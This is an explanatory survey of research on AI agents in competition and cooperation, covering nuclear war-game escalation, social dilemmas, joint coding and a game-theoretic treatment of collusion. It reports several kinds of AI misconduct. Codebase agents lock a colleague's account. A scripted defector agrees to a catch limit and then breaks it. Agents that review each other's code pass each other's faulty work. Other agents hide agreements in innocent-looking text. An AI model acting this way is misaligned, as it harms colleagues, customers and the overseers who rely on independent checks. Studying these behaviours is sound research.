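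Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, or 20 of the 21. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The figure covers every action ranked at or above a limited strike, including two that are only threats, so nuclear weapons may have been used in fewer games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated a lesser strike or threat by GPT-5.2 into it.

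No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves.

The rules explain part of this. A player that conceded lost territory to any opponent that didn't. The game had no negotiated settlement, and civilian deaths didn't affect the score. A nuclear strike was therefore permitted and often advantageous. By contrast, no rule rewarded the codebase agents for disabling a colleague's account. So Payne's tournament is better evidence of how models reason and deceive in a contest that rewards escalation than of how readily they would start one.

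League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own war game, in which two nuclear powers dispute a border, and got a different result. When the AI players set their own agendas, they avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The game turned nuclear only when that side received an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

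League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives, rather than the models' character, cause the escalation. Other analysts attribute it to training text full of coercive strategy. League and Dawson tested three set-ups with only a few runs of each, so they can't decide between these explanations. Their game also differed from Payne's because its players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. A cleaner test would run the same models in four versions of the game, combining a set objective or none with listed or free moves.

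Payne's results suggest that both the model and the situation matter. In a scenario about keeping allies loyal, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening each other's cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. But GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario gave it a deadline.

Instructions also had a large effect in a less warlike game. In *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*, Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues (2025) had agents running on GPT-4o-mini build industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural environment. Agents with no prescribed strategy could, under some conditions, stay at peace and preserve the environment. Some prescribed strategies led to fighting until one agent remained, or to ecological collapse. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*,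 Chupilkin (2026) told 20 models that they were being tested and found that even this single sentence could shift a model's answers about war.

### Do more capable agents compete more dangerously?

These experiments bear on a common worry about future agents. The argument is that companies will give agents goals that can't all be met in one environment, and that these agents will tend to act against whoever is in their way. More capable agents will do so faster and more effectively, so unless they are also more restrained, each new generation will do more damage when goals conflict.

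Goals can easily conflict without anyone intending it, as when three managers each ask for a different programming language. Anthropic saw similar behaviour in real use before it built the experiment, though it doesn't say how often.

There is good evidence that agents act against others that obstruct them when only one can succeed. Every model in the codebase experiment did so at first. The evidence is weaker when agents can settle for another outcome, as League and Dawson's players did before one side received its objective.

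There is also some evidence that greater capability makes attacks more effective. The Mythos models often succeeded in locking the others out, and Anthropic warns that models better at carrying out tasks can also use force sooner.

In the codebase experiment, 98% of Mythos 5's runs ended in a truce, although it should have had one of the worst records if capability simply made rivalry worse. A more capable agent may be better at working out that a rival is just following different orders. Anthropic suspects that such reasoning matters, and it attributes the escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. But it doesn't conclude that greater capability brings cooperation. Newer models also differ from older ones in their training, so the comparison can't show whether capability or training produced the truces.

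Counting truces can also hide harm. Suppose an older model fights clumsily for four hours without locking anyone out, while a newer one locks out its rivals within ten minutes, then apologizes and lets them back in an hour later. The newer model gets credit for a truce, but a colleague who needed to make an urgent repair during that hour would be worse off with the newer model.

A truce also depends on the other agents. Anthropic always matched each model with copies of itself, so Mythos 5 met only agents as ready to settle as it was. Among older models that keep fighting, it might give way and lose, or use its greater skill to win by force. The opponent made a large difference in Payne's tournament, where GPT-5.2's restraint kept the peace for 40 turns against a copy of itself, but it lost every game against other models when there was no deadline.

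## Cooperation between AI agents in social dilemmas and joint work

Agents can fail to cooperate because they are unwilling or because they are unable. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, so the outcome depends on whether it will give up that gain. In joint work, the agents want the same result but have to fit their contributions together. Two agents that both want a working program can still write halves that don't connect. (Cooperation among agents isn't always good for everyone else, as customers find when two shops keep their prices high.)

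### When repetition sustains cooperation

In the pricing game with two shops, the high price could last if a payoff tomorrow was worth at least 4/9 of the same payoff today. A general version of that condition covers every repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets R when both cooperate and P when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S.

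Suppose both agents follow the same rule as the shops, a permanent-punishment strategy: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. With δ again as the weight on a payoff one round later, cooperating is at least as good as defecting now when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A player who defects gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 0.5, the later rounds together have the same weight as the present one, so the gain and the loss cancel. δ can also be the probability that another round takes place, in which case a value of 0.5 means the game lasts two rounds on average.

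In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if the game is likely enough to continue, the same kind of threat can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the single-round game. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium, as with the shops. S doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters to an agent that is unsure of its partner, because the agent gets S if it cooperates and its partner defects.

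### Agents that learn to cooperate

In a sequential social dilemma, cooperation and defection are policies that play out over many steps, rather than single moves as in the prisoner's dilemma. At the reservoir, for example, drawing 18 units can be harmless or ruinous, depending on the water level and the neighbours, so an agent has to learn a pattern of restraint. Joel Leibo and colleagues studied learning agents in such games in 2017.

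Agents that learn side by side often end up defecting. Each treats the other as part of its environment, and defecting brings a higher reward in any given round, whatever the other does. An agent may avoid this outcome if it accounts for the other's learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes two older ways of doing so. In one, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues used in 2018, agent A calculates how its behaviour will change B's next learning step, and behaves so that B learns something that suits A. But A must assume it knows B's learning rule, and the assumption fails if B is making the same calculation about A. In the other method, B learns quickly and A slowly, so A can discover by trial and error how to steer B over many updates. This requires the designer to divide the agents into fast and slow learners beforehand.

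Weis and colleagues used neither device. Their agents were small sequence models, which take the whole history of a game as input and so can adapt during it, even though training changes their parameters only between games. The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learning agent spent half its games with another learning agent and half with simple opponents. Each simple opponent had five fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents were not told whom they were facing.

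Weis and colleagues found that learning agents came to cooperate with one another under two different training methods. The agents defected when the researchers told them who their opponent was or trained them only against another learner.

To find out why, the researchers rebuilt the process in stages. An agent trained only against the fixed opponents learned to recognise an opponent's habits during a game and switch to the best reply. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, making cooperation the other side's best reply while keeping the larger share for itself. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, at first within a game and later from one game to the next.

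This cooperation comes from self-interest, so it doesn't protect a partner that can't retaliate. The best reply to an opponent that always cooperates is still to defect. The evidence is also limited to small networks playing one two-player game. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since they also adapt to their context and train on varied data, but the study did not test any.

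### Language models sharing a commons

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, in which five copies of one language model fish from a shared lake. The lake follows the same rule as the reservoir, but with months instead of seasons and a maximum stock of 100 tons of fish, so the five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. They choose their catches privately and simultaneously, then see what everyone took and talk. Fishing ends if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other versions apply the same mathematics to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

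Each model played 15 games of up to 12 months. GPT-4o kept the resource going to the end in 53% of them, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 in 7%. Most models never did, and groups using the small Llama-3-8B model collapsed in the first month every time. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%.

Piatti and colleagues suspect that the weaker models couldn't foresee how their catches would affect the group. The resource lasted significantly longer when they added a prompt based on universalization, which means considering what would happen if everyone did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the prompt's wording, which says that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. That amount is the sustainable catch, so the agent no longer has to calculate it. The improvement therefore fits the explanation that the agents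 had miscalculated at least as well as the explanation that they lacked goodwill.

Newer models can calculate a sustainable catch. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of four agents in a fishing game. Without a defector, groups running on GPT-5-mini never overfished and lasted all 12 months in every game. The researchers then had one agent follow a plan of defection, typically to agree publicly to take 10 tons, take 25, and keep its language friendly. With a defector, GPT-5-mini groups lasted the full year in 20% of games, and GPT-4.1-mini groups never did. Groups collapsed fastest when the defector was simply greedy, as in that plan, or moved early to set the terms for the others. They lasted longer when it lied strategically, and longest when it only punished others for taking too much.

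Software, not the agents, planned this treachery. It generated several plans for each game and picked one by scoring how well each fitted the intended behaviour, how much it would earn, how hard it would be to detect and how persuasive its messages were. It then revised the plan after every turn. The results show how much damage an agent can do when it defects with this help, but not how often an agent would defect without it.

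A simple instruction can be enough to create a defector. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents form habits over three months, then added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell by almost half. In some games, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### Reasoning, punishment and moral stakes

GovSim suggests that better reasoning helps, because destroying a fishery by miscalculation benefits no one. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a less encouraging pattern in SanctSim, where agents contribute to a common good instead of harvesting one. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which the software multiplies by 1.6 and splits equally. If all seven share one pool,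 each token returns only 0.23 tokens to its contributor, but if they all contribute their full 20 tokens, each gets back 32.

Before contributing, the agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group get 20 extra tokens, which they can keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent either gives another member one token or takes three away. Punishing a free-rider uses up the punisher's tokens but may benefit everyone, so enforcement is a social dilemma too.

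| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning group | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |

The o1 and o3 models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, mostly contributed less than the ordinary models. Across the three settings of o3-mini, however, more reasoning raised contributions and lowered payoffs, until the model earned less than the 40 tokens it would have received if everyone had free-ridden. Punishment probably lowered the payoffs, since each token spent on it destroys four tokens in all, and o3-mini relied on it more as its reasoning increased. The ordinary models usually chose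 rewards over punishment. People in the experiment that inspired SanctSim contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more than they rewarded.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) studies social dilemmas in which defecting is also morally wrong. Its simulation, MoralSim, puts nine models into prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games about honest reporting to a business partner, pollution and customers' privacy. In one game, two companies are training language models. If both respect their users' privacy, they win 50 users each. If only one violates it, that company wins 75 users and its rival gets 25. If both violate it, the scandal reduces the market to 60 users, and they get 30 each.

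Every model cooperated more in these stories than in the same games without moral content, but none cooperated consistently. The share of morally aligned choices ranged from 76% for GPT-4o-mini to 8% for Qwen-3-235B, a reasoning model. Of the other two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 reached 15%, and o3-mini reached 47%, a higher share than some non-reasoning models.

In MoralSim's main experiments, the opponents were scripts that always cooperated or always defected. An agent's choices could not change how its opponent behaved, so defecting always earned more. MoralSim therefore measures how much an agent will give up to do the right thing, not whether it can build a cooperative relationship. Qwen scored low but earned almost the highest payoff it could have.

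### The same model in different games

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared willingness and coordination more directly. They had GPT-5.1 turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each structured as a classic two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons.

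Fifteen models made each choice once, without communicating. In the main results, each model was paired with itself. On average, 61% of outcomes were the best available for the two sides combined. The table gives that percentage for all 15 models and for three of them separately. It excludes an easy game without any conflict.

| Game | Difficulty | All models | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
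|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | defecting pays whatever the other does | 47% | 98% | 59% | 18% |
| Chicken | each wants the other to give way, but disaster follows if neither does | 77% | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| Stag hunt | the best option fails unless both choose it | 57% | 70% | 31% | 85% |
| Battle of the sexes | both want to match but prefer different options | 47% | 68% | 40% | 57% |
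| Coordination | any matching choice will do | 80% | 91% | 81% | 89% |

A single score for "cooperativeness" would hide the difference between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Gemini usually defected when that gave it a higher payoff, but did well in the stag hunt, where cooperating is an agent's best choice as long as its partner cooperates too. GPT-5.2 cooperated more often when that meant a sacrifice, but did much worse in the stag hunt. In the coordination game, models matched partly because they tended to pick whichever option came first. Shuffling the order lowered their success rate by 10.5 percentage points.

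The wording mattered even more. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to the stories, the rate of socially best choices in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the story and gave only the payoffs, models defected in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. In the scenarios, a person describes a decision, so the models' answers are closer to advice than to the actions of an agent with tools and its own principal.

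### Changing the rules

If agents' willingness to cooperate is this fragile, designers may do better to change the rules so that cooperating is in each agent's own interest. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of doing this, using six models and four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They told each model to maximize its own points and paired it with every other model and with itself.

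Under repetition, the same agents meet again, with a weight of 0.8 on each further round. That is high enough to sustain cooperation, since the permanent-punishment formula gives a minimum weight of 0.625 or less for each of the four games. Under reputation, agents change partners every round but see a record of the new partner's past actions.

A mediator is a program that acts for agents who delegate their move to it. For example, it could cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does. A contract makes payments depend on what the agents do. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector give 2 points to the cooperator, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is the better move whatever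 the other agent does. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

In the next table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a calculation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most.

| Rules | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| One round, nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
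| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, also the records of past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

All four kinds of rule can in theory support full cooperation, but reputation did badly in practice, and more information made it worse. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. Mediators did worse than contracts at first because GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate. The gains under contracts were uneven, however. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would earn if everyone cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, in part because it was sometimes too generous.

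The high figures after switching are encouraging because selection usually favours defectors in these games. However, they come from competition among six existing models, and Tewolde and colleagues leave open whether the rules would withstand agents built specifically to exploit them.

Their experiment tests the effect of reasoning more cleanly than SanctSim does, because the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, played both with and without reasoning. When the game was repeated, it scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without. In single rounds, both versions mostly defected. Reasoning helps an agent work out what serves its goal, so it should favour cooperation when defecting destroys the lake, and defection when nobody can respond. That would reconcile the GovSim and SanctSim results, although the gap in SanctSim could equally come from other differences in how companies trained the models.

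Goals and framing may also explain why GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59% of Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas but almost never in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games. Cobben and colleagues set their dilemmas in stories about weapons or elections, while Tewolde and colleagues gave the model the payoffs and told it to maximize them.

Cobben and colleagues also tested mechanisms by adding descriptions of them to the prompts of six models. A mediator that privately recommends a choice to each side raised the share of socially best outcomes from 62% to 93%. In coordination games, such advice gives both sides the same cue. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it shouldn't sway a selfish agent in a prisoner's dilemma, because the agent still does better by ignoring it. Any gain there would come from models' habit of following recommendations, which a developer could train away. In chicken,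 descriptions of binding agreements raised the rate of mutual disaster from 6% to 38%, as models often pressed on when told that the other side would give way.

### Working on the same thing

When agents share a goal, none of them has to sacrifice anything, but their joint work can still fail. Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had 12 hours, a discussion forum and a shared code repository. Agents changed the shared code by submitting proposals, which took effect once an agent merged them.

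Anthropic measured how many proposals the agents merged and how much of the code in a typical agent's files came from other agents. The two measures should be read together because agents can avoid conflicts by never touching the same files.

Agents running on the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files, but their changes clashed and they abandoned most of these changes. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 proposals with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and merged few. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while also doing substantial work on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

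All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds that made them unplayable. Merging more code evidently didn't produce a better game, so the two measures reflect how smoothly agents work together, not the quality of the result. Keeping to separate files may be sensible when a project divides into independent parts, but an open-world game has many parts that need to work together.

Pooling information is another form of joint work. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three facts in favour of Ann, and each also knows one fact in favour of Ben that the others don't. If every fact counts equally, Ben wins by four to three, but each agent starts with three facts for Ann and one for Ben. The group correctly chooses Ben only if its members mention their private facts and the others take them seriously.

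Anthropic ran 400 decisions per model in which groups of four agents chose between two options in hiring, investment or property buying. Groups running on Mythos 5 picked the better option in about 85% of cases. Groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36% of cases, which is worse than chance, because the facts that all four agents knew favored the worse option. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the agents could weigh the evidence but failed to pool it. No agent had a reason to hide anything, so more willingness to cooperate wouldn't obviously have helped.

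A group of agents can also do better than its members would working separately. Anthropic asked 45 agents running on Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 found by agents working independently.

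Those totals greatly exaggerate the benefit of coordination. The group processed 27 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. The group could also search anywhere, while Anthropic had assigned each independent agent a section of the projects' core code. About half of the flaws the group found were outside that core code. Anthropic judges that the two methods found roughly the same number of flaws per token within it.

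The group behaved differently from a collection of individuals, in that its agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But the independent agents had assigned areas to search, and the group found only 12 of the 21 flaws they discovered. To isolate the value of coordination, Anthropic would need to compare the group with 45 agents that had the same budget and freedom to search but no forum.

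## What counts as collusion

Collusion is cooperation among some parties at the expense of others whose interests the setting was meant to protect. Two sellers that agree to restrict supply are colluding, because a market relies on rivalry between sellers to protect customers. An agreement among five agents to take only 10 tons of fish a month each from a shared lake also restricts supply, and fish may cost more as a result. But it is not collusion, because its purpose is to keep the lake alive, and the limit does that.

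Some settings that don involve prices also rely on agents acting independently. If a company has two AI agents check each other's code, and each passes the other's faulty work in return for the same favour, they are colluding against the company.

### A market with two sellers

Two agents, A and B, sell similar products. A seller that charges p while its rival charges p' sells 12 − 2p + p' units a day. If it raises its price by 1, it loses two units of sales, one of which goes to the rival. Each unit costs 3 to supply, so the seller's daily profit is

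(p − 3)(12 − 2p + p').

For a given rival price p', this profit is highest at p = (18 + p')/4. Each seller's price is the best reply to the other's only when both charge 6, which is the competitive price. Each seller then sells 6 units and earns 3 per unit, for a profit of 18.

A single owner of both sellers would set one price, p, for both and earn (p − 3)(12 − p) from each. This profit is highest at p = 7.5, the joint monopoly price, where each seller earns 20.25.

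| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 7 | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| 6.375 | 7.5 | 22.78 | 15.19 |

The last row shows the temptation. If B charges 7.5, A's best reply is 6.375, which earns it about 22.78 for one day. Suppose B responds by charging 6 from then on, so that A can earn no more than 18 on any later day. By the condition for repeated cooperation, A should keep its price at 7.5 only if the weight it puts on the next day's profit is at least

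(22.78 − 20.25)/(22.78 − 18) ≈ 0.53.

A more modest price is easier to sustain. At 7, the best deviation earns about 21.13, and the minimum weight falls to 0.36.

Researchers need a way to compare such outcomes across markets of different sizes. Profit gain expresses profit as a fraction of the distance from competition to joint monopoly:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

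At a price of 7, profit gain is (20 − 18)/(20.25 − 18), or about 0.89. The price has risen only two-thirds of the way from 6 to 7.5, but the sellers have almost nine-tenths of the extra profit, because profit changes little near its maximum. Profit gain is negative when profit falls below 18, as it can in a price war.

Profit gain doesn't measure the customers' losses, which are larger than the sellers' gains. When both prices rise from 6 to 7.5, the sellers together earn 4.50 more a day. The customers pay 13.50 more for the 9 units they still buy and lose another 2.25 in benefit from the 3 units they no longer buy.

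### Economists, courts and AI-safety researchers

Economists usually define collusion as a scheme of reward and punishment that holds the price above the competitive level. Sellers that keep the price up continue to earn high profits, and a seller that undercuts loses more from the response than it gained. An experimenter can test for this by making A charge 6.375 for a day and watching what B does next. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, uses a test of this kind on learning agents. The test requires no evidence of the agents' intent, but someone has to interfere with their prices, which is easy in a simulation and rarely possible in a real market.

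Under competition law, whether pricing counts as collusion depends on how the sellers came to charge the price. In the United States, a violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. European Union law also covers a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but similar prices alone aren't enough. US courts also look for "plus factors". Mondaq's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel-Casinos* gives the exchange of confidential business information as an example.

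When AI-safety researchers define collusion, they mostly start from the harm it does. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) compares two combinations of strategies, a baseline and an alternative, in a partially observable stochastic game, the formal model used for the reservoir. The alternative is weakly collusive if at least two agents (the colluders) each do better than under the baseline and at least one other agent (the victim) does worse. It is strongly collusive if both combinations are also Nash equilibria.

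Foxabbott and colleagues leave secrecy out of their definition because open collusion does the same harm, and they leave out intention because they don't want to assume that artificial systems have intentions. In the duopoly, charging 7.5 instead of 6 is weakly collusive against the customers. It is also strongly collusive if the threat of a return to 6 supports the higher price and both sellers put a weight of at least 0.53 on the next day. The strong version is therefore close to the economists' definition.

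This definition works only if the customers are players in the formal game, because otherwise there are no victims. The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the sellers have been in a price war at 5, where each earns 14. When they return to the competitive price of 6, both gain and the customers lose, so the change counts as weakly collusive. The competitive outcome is therefore a better baseline than the agents' previous behavior.

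Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that language models may have no coherent preferences against which to judge whether they gained. They would let an outside party, such as a platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful. They cite the recent incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, where the harm was clear but any benefit to the agents was not. The objection has less force in a market, because anyone can calculate a seller's profit without knowing the agent's preferences.

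Rose and colleagues also require communication, since otherwise agents are merely coordinating. They count indirect messages and even observing one another's past actions as communication. Their strict definition requires that the communication cause the harmful action, meaning that the agent would have acted differently without it. In practice they accept a correlation between the two, because researchers often can't rerun events without the communication.

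*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) has the broadest of these definitions, which counts any unwanted cooperation between AI systems as collusion. It covers agents that share a goal and never had a reason to compete, such as the two code checkers if both just want the project finished. It also leaves open who decides what is unwanted. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion more narrowly, as secret coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. Under this definition, two agents that openly kept prices high would not be colluding.

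### Explicit, tacit and emergent collusion

In explicit collusion, the parties communicate an agreement. In tacit collusion, their conduct alone sustains the result, as when each seller sees that the other answers every price cut. Hammond and colleagues warn that this distinction may not hold for AI systems, whose communication can look very different from human communication. For example, an agent might post a price of 7.5 at three in the morning, when nobody is buying, to see whether its rival follows, so that its conduct also works as a message. Agents can also hide an agreement in innocent-looking text. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* lists this covert collusion separately, though it is explicit in the sense used here because the agents communicate.

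Ghaemi uses "emergent" for collusion that arises as an unintended result of agents optimizing in a shared environment. Nobody specified it in the code, the instructions or the training goal. Emergent and deliberate collusion can each be explicit or tacit.

In a British case from 2016, by contrast, people made the agreement and software carried it out. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance*, two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other and set their repricing software to undercut everyone else.

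| | People intended it | Emergent |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | the poster sellers agree, then program their software | two agents told only to maximize profit exchange messages and agree on 7.5 |
| **Tacit** | each company separately tells its agent to match its rival's price and never cut first | two learning agents settle at 7.5 after watching each other's prices |

The line between intended and emergent collusion isn't always sharp. An instruction to "avoid price wars" doesn't mention collusion, but it steers an agent toward it. Collusion that emerges without any instruction also stops being unintended once the company notices it and leaves the agent running.

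### Hard cases

Under all of these definitions, two sellers are colluding if they promise to charge 7.5, do so, and punish any price cut. The definitions differ on the following cases.

| Case | Economists' definition | Competition law | Weak collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers match a public price | yes, if matching makes undercutting unprofitable | no, without an agreement or concerted practice | yes, if both earn more than under competition |
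| Two sellers use the same model | only if undercutting would bring punishment | only with further evidence of coordination | yes, if both earn more than under competition |
| Learners never discovered undercutting | no | no | yes |
| A seller proposes a price floor and breaks it | no | yes, if the other seller agreed | no, because the other seller loses |

**Matching a public price.** Suppose both sellers charge 7.5, and each one's software reads the other's website and matches any cut before a customer notices. If A cuts its price to 6.375, its profit falls from 20.25 to about 18.98, so it has no reason to cut. Matching deters price cuts as a punishment would, which satisfies the economists' definition of collusion. But prices can also move together under competition. If the cost of a unit rises from 3 to 5, the competitive price rises to about 7.33, and two competing sellers will both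 charge it. An observer therefore has to recalculate the competitive price before treating a shared high price as a warning sign. The legal risk is lower when sellers use only public information. PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing* reports that courts have been more receptive to claims about pooled confidential data than to claims about public data or a company's own data.

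**Using the same model.** Suppose A and B each ask the same language model what to charge, and it recommends 7.5 to both. Hammond and colleagues note that two decisions can match because of a common cause, which here is the model. As at the reservoir, an agent that knows its rival is a copy of itself can expect it to make the same choice, so the sellers can keep the price at 7.5 without threats. Rose and colleagues' definition excludes this case because the sellers neither exchanged messages nor saw each other's prices, even though customers pay what they would pay a cartel.

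In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) describe a small experiment in which two firms, both using Google's Gemini, decided how much to make of two products. The firms could see past prices and quantities but not each other's profits or strategies. When their instructions stressed efficiency, each firm dominated one product after two rounds. When the instructions told them to outperform the rival, they had only partly specialised after five. Jain and Kiran interpret this as the firms dividing up the market. They may be right, but they give no competitive benchmark, and firms with different costs would specialise under competition too. They also describe only ten rounds under each set of instructions and don't test firms using different models, so the experiment can't establish that sharing a model caused the split.

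**Never having discovered undercutting.** Two learning agents might settle at 7.5 because neither has tried 6.375 often enough to find out how profitable it is. If an experimenter makes A charge 6.375, B keeps charging 7.5, and A earns 22.78 a day as long as B doesn't react. Economists would call this a failure to learn. A high price that rests on ignorance should fall once one agent learns more or a better-informed rival enters the market, while one that rests on punishment may last. Customers lose the same amount today either way, and Foxabbott and colleagues' weak definition counts the failure to learn as collusion.

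Real learning agents can fall between these two cases. In Frick's simulations, learned punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable 36% of the time. Where punishment didn't support the high prices, an agent would typically have gained only hundredths of a percent by undercutting. By comparison, A's undercutting in the duopoly raises its profit for the day by 12.5%. A pass-or-fail test would treat a tiny unexploited gain and a large one alike, so researchers should also report the size of the gain.

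**Proposing a price floor and breaking it.** A sends B a message suggesting that neither charge less than 7.5. B agrees and charges 7.5, but A charges 6.375. A earns 22.78, and B earns 15.19, which is less than B would earn under competition. The weak definition doesn't apply because it requires at least two colluders to gain. The economists' definition doesn't apply either, because nothing kept A at the high price. But competitors break the law by agreeing to fix prices, and A's later cheating is no defense. If B had ignored the message, there would have been no agreement.

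The law has good reason to prohibit this. Customers are still worse off than under competition, because both prices are above 6, and A might keep its word next time. The case also gives researchers a reason to record what simulated agents propose as well as what they charge. A researcher who looked only at profits would see that one seller did much better than the other, but would miss the proposal to collude.

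### Where the law stands

Requiring an agreement leaves gaps, because high prices harm customers however they came about. One reason for the requirement is that sellers can hardly avoid noticing their rivals' prices. Another is that a ban on high prices alone would require courts to work out the competitive price for every product. The rule also catches many human cartels, because people often have to talk to fix a price and keep everyone to it. Learning agents may be able to reach the same price without talking, so the rule could miss more of the harm as companies hand pricing over to them.

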